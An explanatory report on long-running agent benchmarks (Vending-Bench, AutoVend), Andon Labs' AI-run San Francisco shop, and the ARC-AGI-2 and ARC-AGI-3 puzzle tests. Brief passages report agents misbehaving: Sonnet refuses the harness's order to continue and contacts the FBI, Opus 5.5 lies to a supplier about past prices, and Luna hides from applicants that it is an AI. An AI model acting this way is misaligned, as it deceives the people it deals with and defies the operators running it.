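Sonnet's five runs varied so much that their average doesn't describe a typical one. Only three ended with more than the initial $500, so those three must have averaged about $3,370. In the worst run, Sonnet sold nothing. The results split because a successful business grows by spending its profits on more stock, while an agent that stops trading stays near its starting balance or slowly loses it to the daily fee. If one of the good runs had failed, Sonnet's average would have been almost $600 lower.

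The person played only once, so we can't tell how much human results vary. When the researchers asked, the person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they played. That is probably right for a task this simple, but it wasn't tested.

### From a late delivery to the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. Suppliers confirmed orders by e-mail and gave an expected delivery date. The trouble began when Sonnet assumed, on the morning of a delivery, that the goods had already arrived. It told the second agent to fill the machine, but the delivery was not due until later that day, so the second agent reported an error.

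Sonnet acted as if the system had broken down, whereas a person would probably have waited a few hours and checked the storage again. It also treated ten days without sales as the end of the business, although the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to an imaginary executive team, and about 50 messages later announced that the business was closing.

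The simulation kept charging $2 a day. Sonnet reported this to the FBI as theft from a closed account, calling it an automated financial crime. Whenever the model stopped using its tools, the harness sent a standard message telling it to continue its mission. Sonnet refused, saying that the business was dead and the matter now belonged to the police. It later wrote that the laws of physics ruled out the business's existence, and its last message was blank. By Sonnet's own count, it had lost $24 and had $476 left, which equals the score of its worst run.

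Sonnet could have corrected the original mistake by checking its storage again. Instead, it treated each false conclusion as a fact and drew the next one from it, much as the office shopkeeper did when it claimed to wear a blazer. The harness's standard message contained nothing that contradicted these conclusions.

Other models misjudged deliveries in the same way but reacted differently. o3-mini searched in vain for someone to fix the problem, then spent about 1,300 messages typing the names of its tools as ordinary text instead of calling them. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked for its goods only once, before they arrived, and so accused the supplier of keeping its money. It threatened legal action every day, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second.

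Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up and started writing a story about a despairing agent. In the middle of the story, it reread a delivery e-mail, noticed the date, and worked out that the goods had arrived after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It then went back to selling. The model could evidently understand what had gone wrong, but it took hundreds of messages to check the e-mail again.

### Did a full context window cause the collapses?

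Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents stopped selling around when their 30,000-token window filled up. Sonnet stopped an average of 51 days after its window filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its window would have. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that the breakdowns don't stem from memory limits.

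The correlation is weak support for that conclusion, because it depends on one model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation across the other eight models is 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst scores are also identical, which suggests that its figures come from a single run. Even a high correlation wouldn't prove that memory was the cause, because a model that sends many messages per simulated day takes fewer days both to fill its context window and to reach the 2,000-message limit.

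Long inputs might confuse a model, in which case its performance should decline as its context window fills and then level off. Losing old information could also hurt performance, but only after the window is full. For seven of the nine models, sales stopped, on average, after the window had filled, so the timing doesn't rule out lost information as a cause.

An experiment that varied the size of the context window gives better evidence. GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens than with 30,000 or 10,000, so a lack of room did not hold it back. This was a small model with five runs per setting, and a stronger one might have made better use of the space. Sonnet's notes also suggest that room was not the problem, since it wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read any of them.

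The strongest evidence against the memory explanation comes from the records of the runs. In the typical collapse, the agent misjudged a delivery it had recently ordered, then lost coherence and failed to reconsider. Forgetting may have contributed more to a slower decline, in which all the models used their tools much less after about 120 simulated days. At times o3-mini did nothing but skip from one day to the next.

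### A simulated year with dishonest suppliers

In November 2025 Andon Labs replaced the test with a harder one, *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent again starts with $500, but it runs the business for a full simulated year and is scored only on its bank balance at the end. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after making an attractive offer. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The software trims the agent's older history, so the agent has to rely on improved tools for notes and reminders.

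A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. An Andon Labs slide comparing the lengths of well-known agent tests lists 2,000 turns for Vending-Bench 2 and 175 or fewer for the others (AI Engineer, 2026).

At launch, the best average balance was about $5,478. Claude Opus 4.6 raised it to $8,018 in February 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. Andon Labs reports that the leading models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of decline. The slowdown after 120 days was therefore a weakness of the early models and is not inevitable for language models in long runs.

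Progress has been less regular within each company. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives Opus 5.5 an average of $9,235, against $11,182 for Opus 5. That difference might be luck, since the leaderboard lists a spread of $2,094 on either side of Opus 5's average. Luck is a less likely explanation for the result of Claude Fable 5.1, which made $5,422, slightly less than the best model of the previous November. Repeating runs until such differences become clear is expensive, because a simulated year cost $810 in fees for Astra and $476 for Opus 5.5.

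Astra made $15,515, while a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to an Andon Labs estimate cited by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. No person earned that amount. Andon Labs took the most profitable product that models had found in early runs, assumed that a good player could negotiate its price down by half, and allowed 60 days for working out the best way to stock the machine from the sales figures. That gave about $206 a day for the remaining ten months. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed discount, so it doesn't show that people do four times as well as Astra. In the one human run of the original test, the person made less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on average.

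The newer agents also bargain much harder than the office shopkeeper, which gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. It also refused refunds to customers. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true one was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. GPT-6 Astra reached the top of the table without lying by that standard.

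### Twenty machines and an old formula

Andon Labs designs the simulation, runs the models and publishes the results, and Epoch AI takes its figures from the same leaderboard. In October 2026, researchers at StepFun, a Chinese AI company, and several universities published a separate test, *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). It puts one agent in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with 40,000 yuan and a catalogue of 1,372 products. Simulated demand is based on six months of sales from 99 real machines. Goods reach a shared warehouse about three days after an order, and every visit to a machine costs 35 yuan.

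The team compared five models with a conventional program that uses the newsvendor formula, which weighs the cost of running out against the cost of having a unit left over. If a missed sale loses 3 yuan and an unsold item loses 1, the shop should stock enough to meet demand three times out of four, because 3/(3+1) is 75%. The program estimates demand from the past 30 days and refills the machines weekly.

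| Manager | Average final assets, in yuan | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 | 11% |
| Conventional program | 209,000 | 1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 | 46% |

The spread is the standard deviation divided by the average. The program's spread is tiny across three simulations with different random demand. Each model had three runs with the same random seed, yet its results varied far more. So most of the variation must come from the models' choices, which differ from run to run and lead to different sales.

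All 15 runs by language models made money, and none ended in anything like a letter to the FBI. Most of the models were still mediocre managers. Sonnet 5.5 wasted hardly any stock, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of the days, often while the warehouse held the right products. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, although some of them had not sold at all during that period. It also bought 80 more units of one product when the warehouse already held 2,158.

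Some errors came back after the agent had fixed them. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of several machines when only three units were left. It corrected the plan, then proposed the same impossible deliveries five days later. Shi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common each error is. The researchers also found that daily growth was lower near the end than near the start in 13 of the 15 runs, though changing conditions and stock levels may explain part of the decline.

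The models' training data very likely covered the newsvendor formula, which economists published in 1951, but that doesn't ensure the models can apply it consistently to 20 machines for half a year. A short program does this almost perfectly.

### Luna's store in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, and put an AI agent called Luna in charge. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna runs on a Claude model and received $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna set the prices and the work schedule and chose the stock, which included snacks, candles, board games and books about AI.

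Luna handled much of the preparation. The Ukrainian outlet BZh, relaying a Bloomberg report, says Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. It also interviewed job applicants, but didn't always tell them that it was an AI. When one applicant remarked that Luna's camera seemed to be off, Luna answered that it had no face.

The shop soon lost about $13,000. Luna calculated that it needed sales of roughly $500 a day to break even, and the rent alone is about half of that. Luna still predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, but the founders thought this unlikely. They planned to replace the model whenever a better one came out.

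Luna's most conspicuous mistake was buying too many scented candles. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) says it did so repeatedly, and also mentions missing price tags, scheduling errors and an attempt to recruit someone in Afghanistan. Luna told callers it had ordered tea from a particular vendor, although the shop doesn't sell tea. At first it scheduled too few people for busy weekends, and it changed this only after talking to the staff.

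In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder. Luna then applied the policy, so this looks like a real failure of memory. Luna didn't have final responsibility, because Andon Labs is the legal employer and its staff handle employment matters.

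The latest account is also the most negative. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays SFGATE's report of a visit, describes a shop that has no customers, sells nothing useful and is losing money fast. The visit may have fallen on a quiet day, but Luna's three months had ended long before September.

Andon Labs benefits from the attention even when the shop loses money. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the company, and admits that his own article helps it do so. In September Andon Labs announced that it was opening up its platform. The founders gave a different reason for the shop in a blog post quoted by Observer. They expect AI-run businesses to come anyway and would rather run the first ones themselves and monitor them closely. Both motives can be true,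 but odd mistakes attract publicity, so the reports may make them seem more common than they are.

The company also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent bought eggs for a kitchen that had no stove.

### What the simulation leaves out

Luna's error with the candles closely resembles two from the simulations. Kimi K3 kept ordering products it already had plenty of, and in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best run of the first Vending-Bench, the agent bought new goods when it could have refilled the machine from storage. In all three cases, the agent apparently reacted to one sign that stock was needed without checking everything it had. The forgotten lateness policy resembles GLM-5.3-Flash's impossible deliveries, since both agents had settled a question and later failed to use the answer. Such errors don't depend on a physical shop, so researchers can study them in a simulation and repeat each run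 from the same start.

The eggs are a different kind of problem. In a simulation, the designers have already decided which facts matter, and the agent can find out almost all of them by calling a tool. In a real kitchen, nobody may think to mention that there is no stove, and the agent has to realise that it should ask. Missing price tags are a similar problem, because the software can have the correct price while the shelf shows none. A vending simulation also has no employees who arrive late or need a day off.

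Attracting customers is also harder in a real shop. The simulated machines have customers from the start, and the agent only has to offer them reasonable goods at reasonable prices, whereas Luna had to give people a reason to visit. A model can earn $15,000 from one simulated machine without having to do this, so a high score on Vending-Bench 2 is weak evidence that it could make Andon Market profitable.

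In some ways the real shop is easier to run than the simulated business. Luna's employees can point out a gap in the schedule or remind it of a rule, whereas Sonnet wrote to a support team that didn't exist and received only the standard message to carry on. The employees' help makes the shop safer to run, but it also makes it harder to tell how far the agent is responsible for the results.

Andon Market is also a single run, and Andon Labs intends to change the model during it. In the first Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet started two runs under identical conditions, sold nothing in one and finished the other with several times its initial net worth. A second run of Luna with the same budget and lease might have bought fewer candles or failed to open the store.

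## ARC-AGI-2: grid puzzles that people solve and models did not

Unlike running a shop, which requires an agent to act sensibly for months, an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes a person a few minutes, so neither forgetting nor a long run can explain a wrong answer. The leading models got nearly all of these puzzles wrong in May 2025 but nearly all of them right by September 2026.

### A small puzzle in words

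A simple puzzle of this type might give two solved examples. In the first, the input is a three-by-three grid that is black except for a red cell at the left end of the middle row, and in the output the whole middle row is red. In the second, the input has a blue cell at the left end of the top row, and in the output the whole top row is blue. The solver then receives a grid with a green cell at the left end of the bottom row. To produce the correct output, a grid with a green bottom row, the solver has to work out from the examples that a coloured cell spreads across its row.

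Models usually receive the grids as digits. If 0 stands for black and 2 for red, the first example turns 000, 200, 000 into 000, 222, 000. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns. The solver has two attempts to get every cell right.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Many of its puzzles were nearly as simple as this one, and a program could solve them by brute force, trying huge numbers of combinations of operations such as rotating, cropping and recolouring until one reproduced all the examples. According to Chollet and colleagues, the best entry in a 2020 contest solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, but all the entries together solved 49%, mostly by brute force. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) attributes this weakness to puzzles that needed only one or two steps of reasoning. In late 2024 a preview version of o3 scored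 76% on ARC-AGI-1. With far more computation, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle, it scored 88%.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and more complicated rules. A harder version of the puzzle above might use a grey cell in the corner of some grids to show that colours spread down instead of across, and a red cell next to a yellow one to show that red cells spread as yellow. The solver would have to work out both rules, and how they combine, from the same few examples. In one real puzzle, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured objects and fits each one into the hole of the same shape. In another, coloured rectangles with holes form a key, and each shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

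### How people did

Chollet's team tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, who received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each puzzle they solved. Participants solved 62% of the test grids they attempted. The team then kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. On those, the success rate was 66% by test grid and 75% by puzzle. Participants' results had no clear relationship with their occupation, programming skill or mathematical background.

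The leaderboard lists a human panel at 100% because of how the team selected the puzzles, but a typical participant scored well below that. Participants' average scores may understate what people can do, since any puzzle a person looked at for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, and the $5 reward gave people a reason to skip the hard ones. The average time per puzzle was 2.7 minutes, though *ARC-AGI-3* later put it at about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

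### From 3% to 95%

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set. These models run on their companies' servers, so some of those puzzles may have leaked. The private set is for contests in which programs run offline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* explains that the organisation runs and verifies the tests on the semi-private sets, while all other results on the leaderboard are self-reported scores on public puzzles.

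According to ARC Prize, the best verified commercial model in late 2025 was Claude Opus 4.5. Johan Land, an independent researcher, took the lead in February 2026 with a harness that combined several models. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the method and reproduces that month's leaderboard. The highest scores come from a table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026.

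| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle | Verified by ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% | not given | yes |
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | November 2025 | 24.0% (private set) | $0.20 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 | yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | late 2025 | 54.0% | about $31 | yes |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | by February 2026 | 52.9% | $1.90 | yes |
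| Land's harness | February 2026 | 72.9% | $38.99 | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by September 2026 | 92.5% | not given | OpenAI's table |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | not given | OpenAI's table |

Chollet's team doesn't treat scores below 5% as meaningful, because a model can solve a few puzzles through patterns that happen to work. So o3's 3.0% was close to zero, and its small lead over other models of the time isn't evidence that it was more capable.

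The 95.0% score is less certain than the verified scores because OpenAI reports each model's best result at any reasoning setting and the table doesn't identify the set of puzzles. But Claude Opus 5, a competitor's model, has 90.4% in the same table, so the rise isn't limited to one company's models. Both scores are well above the human average of 66% to 75%. The human panel cost $17 per puzzle, according to the leaderboard, which is less than half as much as Land's harness but about nine times as much as GPT-5.2.

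### What raised the scores

Longer reasoning accounts for part of the rise. GPT-5.2 scored 43.3% on its high reasoning setting, at a cost of $1.39 per puzzle, and 52.9% on its highest, at $1.90. The extra reasoning isn't always necessary. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of the older puzzles with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

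Models also do better when a harness checks their work. Every puzzle comes with solved examples, so the harness can test a rule without having the final answer. It prompts the model for a rule, written as a Python program or in plain English, and applies it to the example inputs. If the results differ from the example outputs, the harness sends the errors back to the model, which revises the rule. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call this a refinement loop in *ARC Prize 2025* and describe it as the defining theme of the year. One such harness, from the company Poetiq, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, at about 38 times the cost. GPT-5.2 soon scored almost as high without such a harness, at a sixteenth of the cost of running Poetiq's.

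The contest winners had a small computing budget, so they trained small models. The NVARC team generated large numbers of practice puzzles to train its model, then trained it further on the examples in each new puzzle before it answered. A program called CompressARC uses no practice puzzles. It starts each puzzle with a random network and learns only from that puzzle. It solved 4% of ARC-AGI-2, about as much as o3 had.

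Without training a model, Land built a harness that collected up to 29 candidate answers to each puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Of the full 29, eight came from giving the models the grids as digits, ten from giving them pictures of the grids, and 11 from having them write a program to transform the input. If the early candidates agreed, the harness stopped there to save money. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read the reasoning behind all the candidates, and each chose two answers. The harness submitted the two answers with the most points from these choices as its two attempts.

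A majority vote is the simplest way to choose among candidates, but on hard puzzles most of them often make the same mistake. In one case, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer, eight agreed on another, and only one was right. The examples didn't make clear what happens at the edge of the grid, so the judges used their two attempts to cover both possibilities. On the public puzzles, Land's harness solved 128 of 167 test grids. The judges' selections gained seven grids over a majority vote, and a judge pieced together one more from several flawed candidates. For another 17 grids, at least one candidate was right but the judges chose others.

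Land's results conflict with the emphasis on refinement loops. Revision is central to Poetiq's method, but Land found that asking models to revise their answers made his harness worse because the candidates became too similar. Both findings could be correct, since revision helps a model repair a rule that is nearly right, but Land's harness relied on many independent ideas, and a model that revises an early idea may never try a different one.

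### Practice on similar puzzles

ARC Prize publishes hundreds of puzzles for developers to train models on, and companies can generate many more. Training on these doesn't let a model memorize the hidden puzzles, but it can make the model familiar with the format and the usual tricks. It is unclear whether the models learned to handle unfamiliar puzzles in general or only puzzles of this kind.

Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while reasoning about a grid of digits, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colours the puzzles use, but the instructions had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC, so the model must have seen a good deal of ARC data in training. They believe that such training now inflates scores on both versions of the test, though they can't tell by how much or whether companies did it deliberately.

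In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced the ten digits in the public puzzles with symbols such as ! and @, which leaves the puzzles' logic unchanged, and gave them to GPT-5.2 at a medium reasoning setting. On ARC-AGI-2 the model's score fell from 22.5% to 16.8% in one run and from 23.5% to 13.5% in another. On ARC-AGI-1 it fell by about 14 points both times. The team concludes that the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits.

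Another possible explanation is that the symbols might be harder to read than numbers even for a model that had never seen an ARC puzzle, because tables of numbers are common in ordinary data and program code and tables of punctuation marks are rare. Land compared nine ways of writing the grids and found that a poor choice lowered performance by roughly 10%. Plain comma-separated values did best, ahead of the bracketed lists in which developers normally receive the puzzles. If familiarity with the published files were the main cause of such differences, the bracketed lists should have done best.

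Land's scores are also evidence against models having simply memorized answers. The public puzzles have been online since 2025, and he tuned his harness on them, yet it scored 76.1% on them and 72.9% on the semi-private ones, where it ran without some of its tools. Memorized answers should have produced a much larger gap. But training on many similar puzzles would raise both scores and is harder to detect. Repeating the symbol test with GPT-6 Astra on hidden puzzles would show whether its 95% depends on the familiar digits.

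### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also get the right answer without finding the rule the designer intended. Beger's team studied this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about concepts such as above and below, inside and outside, or same and different. They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule along with the answer, then judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one.

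In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples, but the numbers are only labels, and it gave a wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often and take the second smallest, which happened to give the right colour.

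When the models worked from text and could run Python, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. The figure for people is less reliable, because about 19% of the rules they wrote for correct answers were missing or too unclear to judge. People also saw coloured pictures rather than rows of digits, so they had no numbers to mislead them.

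A model may not have reached its answer by the rule it stated, but in more than 90% of the cases the team checked, the answer followed from that rule. So accuracy overstates how often these models found the intended idea. The study covers models from 2025 and puzzles easier than ARC-AGI-2's, whose more complicated examples may rule out more of the accidental patterns.

### Misread pictures or poor reasoning?

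The same study compared text with pictures. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had already reported that the version of GPT-4 that accepted images did substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text version. Beger and colleagues found a very large gap between text and pictures.

| Solver, one attempt per puzzle | Text | Picture | Picture, with Python |
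|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

The models often got the grid size wrong when they worked from a picture. With Python, o3 could use image-processing software to read the cells, which probably explains its improvement.

A score based only on the final grid understates how much the models understood. Working from pictures with Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% and produced the correct grid for 5.8%.

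Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to measure the share of failures that come from perception. They used three sets of picture puzzles: Mini-ARC, which has small grids; Bongard-LOGO, where the solver works out what one group of drawings has in common; and ACRE, where the solver works out which objects make a board light up. A model first described each picture separately, so that the description couldn't reveal a rule that only appears when pictures are compared. The model then worked on the puzzle using both the pictures and the descriptions.

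The descriptions raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO. On ACRE, the score of LLaVA-1.5, a weaker open model, rose from 22% to 34.5% with descriptions. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and LLaVA did the reasoning, the score rose to 82.5%, close to the 93% that GPT-4o scored alone. So most of the difference between the two models on ACRE came from how well they read the pictures. The team also checked the models' reasoning by hand and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception.

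Better perception would probably fix fewer than that 80% of failures, because Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. If a model misread a picture, its failure counted as a perception error even if it would also have failed to find the rule. With the descriptions, GPT-4o still failed four out of five Mini-ARC puzzles, and about a third of the remaining errors in the team's sample were reasoning errors. Writing the descriptions also gave the model extra time on the problem, and the prompts directed it towards the features people notice, so better perception may not explain the whole gain.

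The two studies agree that models understand picture puzzles better than their scores suggest, but disagree about what this means for the official ARC results. Wang's team assumes that the leading models receive the puzzles as images, and argues that their low scores make machine reasoning look weaker than it is. Beger's team says that nearly all ARC evaluations use text, and that scores on text overstate the models' abilities. Beger's team appears to be right about the format, since the ARC Prize harness gave Gemini the puzzles as lists of digits. If o3 also received no images, misreading them can't explain its 3.0% score.

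A weaker version of the perception argument still holds. Wang's team points out that people find the puzzles much harder as rows of digits than as coloured grids. Digits probably cause models the same trouble as the Pokémon map typed out in characters. Beger's team found that the models' rules mentioned cells, rows and values more often than people's did, and objects and shapes less often.

Land's results show that the form of the puzzle mattered on ARC-AGI-2 itself. His harness produced all 29 candidate answers for 130 test grids. It solved six of these grids only from pictures, seven only by writing a program and two only from text. One puzzle required magnifying a small region, and seven of the ten picture candidates got it right, compared with one of the eight text candidates and none of the programs. Slightly distorted pictures worked better than exact ones. Land suspects that exact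 pictures led the models to read the cells one by one instead of looking at the shapes.

But for 21 of those 130 grids, no candidate was correct, whatever its form. One of these puzzles shows shapes that resemble spaceships with coloured particles inside. The solver has to recognise each ship, separate its inside from its outside, work out which way it is heading, and then move the particles to extend its nose. Land attributes many of these failures to long chains of steps in which each step depends on the last, the difficulty that Chollet's team had designed into the puzzles.

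## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of small video games with no stated rules or goals. The solver has to gather evidence by playing, whereas an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle provides all the evidence from the start. The best model scored about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. By September, the best score was 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how much of its earlier work the model could keep.

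### A game as a player meets it

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Each action produces a new screen, or a short series of screens if something moves. Nothing else changes until the player acts again. People see the colours, while models receive each screen as text. *ARC-AGI-3* reproduces the models' instructions, which say little more than that this is a game, the goal is to win and the reply should contain an action. Players have to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

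One game, known only as cd82, has a container, some paint and a small picture in the top-left corner. One key turns the container and another dips it, and a player notices both effects within a few moves. It is harder to work out that the picture is the target and that the container's position decides which side gets the paint. After that, the player only has to turn the container the right way before dipping it.

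Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random key presses sometimes solve it, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new rules. A player can restart a level, but the restart counts as an action (*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, 2026).

The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". They also required each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set, so models can't benefit from walkthroughs as they do in Pokémon. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, with 183 levels in total according to *Schema* (2026). The official scores come from 55 hidden games, which are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently. ARC Prize reserves the other 55 for its contest.

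### How the score counts actions

If the median person who completed a level took *h* actions and the agent took *a*, the agent scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a maximum of 115%. An unfinished level scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning for longer before a move doesn't lower the score.

Suppose the median person completes a level in 20 actions. An agent that also takes 20 scores 100%. One that takes 40 is half as efficient and scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops official runs at five times the human count, so an agent that needs 120 actions scores 0%.

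Later levels carry more weight. In a six-level game, the first level is worth one share of the score, the second two, and so on up to six, for a total of 21. An agent that plays three levels at human speed and then gets stuck earns 6 shares, or 29%. An agent that finishes the whole game with twice as many actions as a person earns 25%. A score in the twenties can therefore mean either failure halfway through or slow success. A score of half a per cent must mean that some levels were left unfinished, because an agent that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would still get 4%.

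The original scoring rule was stricter because it compared agents with the second-best person on each level. ARC Prize found a level where players could miss the lowest action count because of an early choice they made without enough information, so luck affected the comparison. It switched to comparing agents with the median person and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. The best score at launch was 0.37% under the old rule, as The Decoder reported, and 0.50% under the new one.

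### How people did

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them similarly to the ARC-AGI-2 testers, again including $5 for each success. Testers had one attempt at each game and were prompted to stop after 20 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people had completed every level. As with ARC-AGI-2, its claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore follows from how it selected the games.

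In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten people who tried the public game r11l completed it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. Across the 25 public games, 145 of the 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the people ARC Prize tested scored 48% on average, far below the 90% that the newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, claims people reliably exceed.

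As with the earlier puzzles, even that may understate what people can do. In the full study, half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many participants probably gave up early.

### What went wrong in the first months

The scores on the hidden games stayed near zero through the spring, then rose very quickly.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
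| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | spring 2026 | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | 99.9% |

Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%, finished Pokémon Red in May. In Pokémon it had prior knowledge of the game and more help from its harness, including lasting notes and saved screenshots. Since it got through Pokémon's caves but failed almost every level here, it must have relied heavily on either that knowledge or that help.

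ARC Prize examined 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to find out what was going wrong. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each public game, and a person checked the findings. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models most often identified what an action did but not what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had noted the paint. It never connected these facts with the picture in the corner, and it scored zero.

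The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. It then used its actions to test Breakout's rules. Knowledge of other games, which was so useful in Pokémon, made the models perform worse here.

Models sometimes completed a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level could be completed despite this mistake. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to try to fill them and never completed the level. It scored 2.04% for the game. The first of seven levels is worth 1/28 of the game's total score, so this result implies that the median person needed about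 28 actions for the first level.

The two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus settled quickly on a theory and kept it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 considered many theories without committing to one. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 correctly described a mirror effect, then suggested the game might be Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

The models failed to learn an unfamiliar game even after seeing the relevant facts, which looks like strong evidence of weak general ability. But OpenAI later pointed out that the harness discarded its models' private reasoning after every action. A model that has to work out the game afresh on each move will naturally keep reconsidering how it works, as GPT-5.5 did. Lost reasoning explains Opus's failure less convincingly, because its false theory about clicking lasted from one level into the next.

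Perception probably mattered less. In a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% in a harness from Duke University that let it use Python to search its history. ARC Prize concludes that difficulty reading the screen wasn't why the models failed. The tr87 result supports this for that game, but in bp35 the same model scored 0% with and without the harness, possibly for a different reason. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an attempt to rewrite five of the games as short strings of text, which could not reproduce them exactly because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial.

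### From pictures to equations

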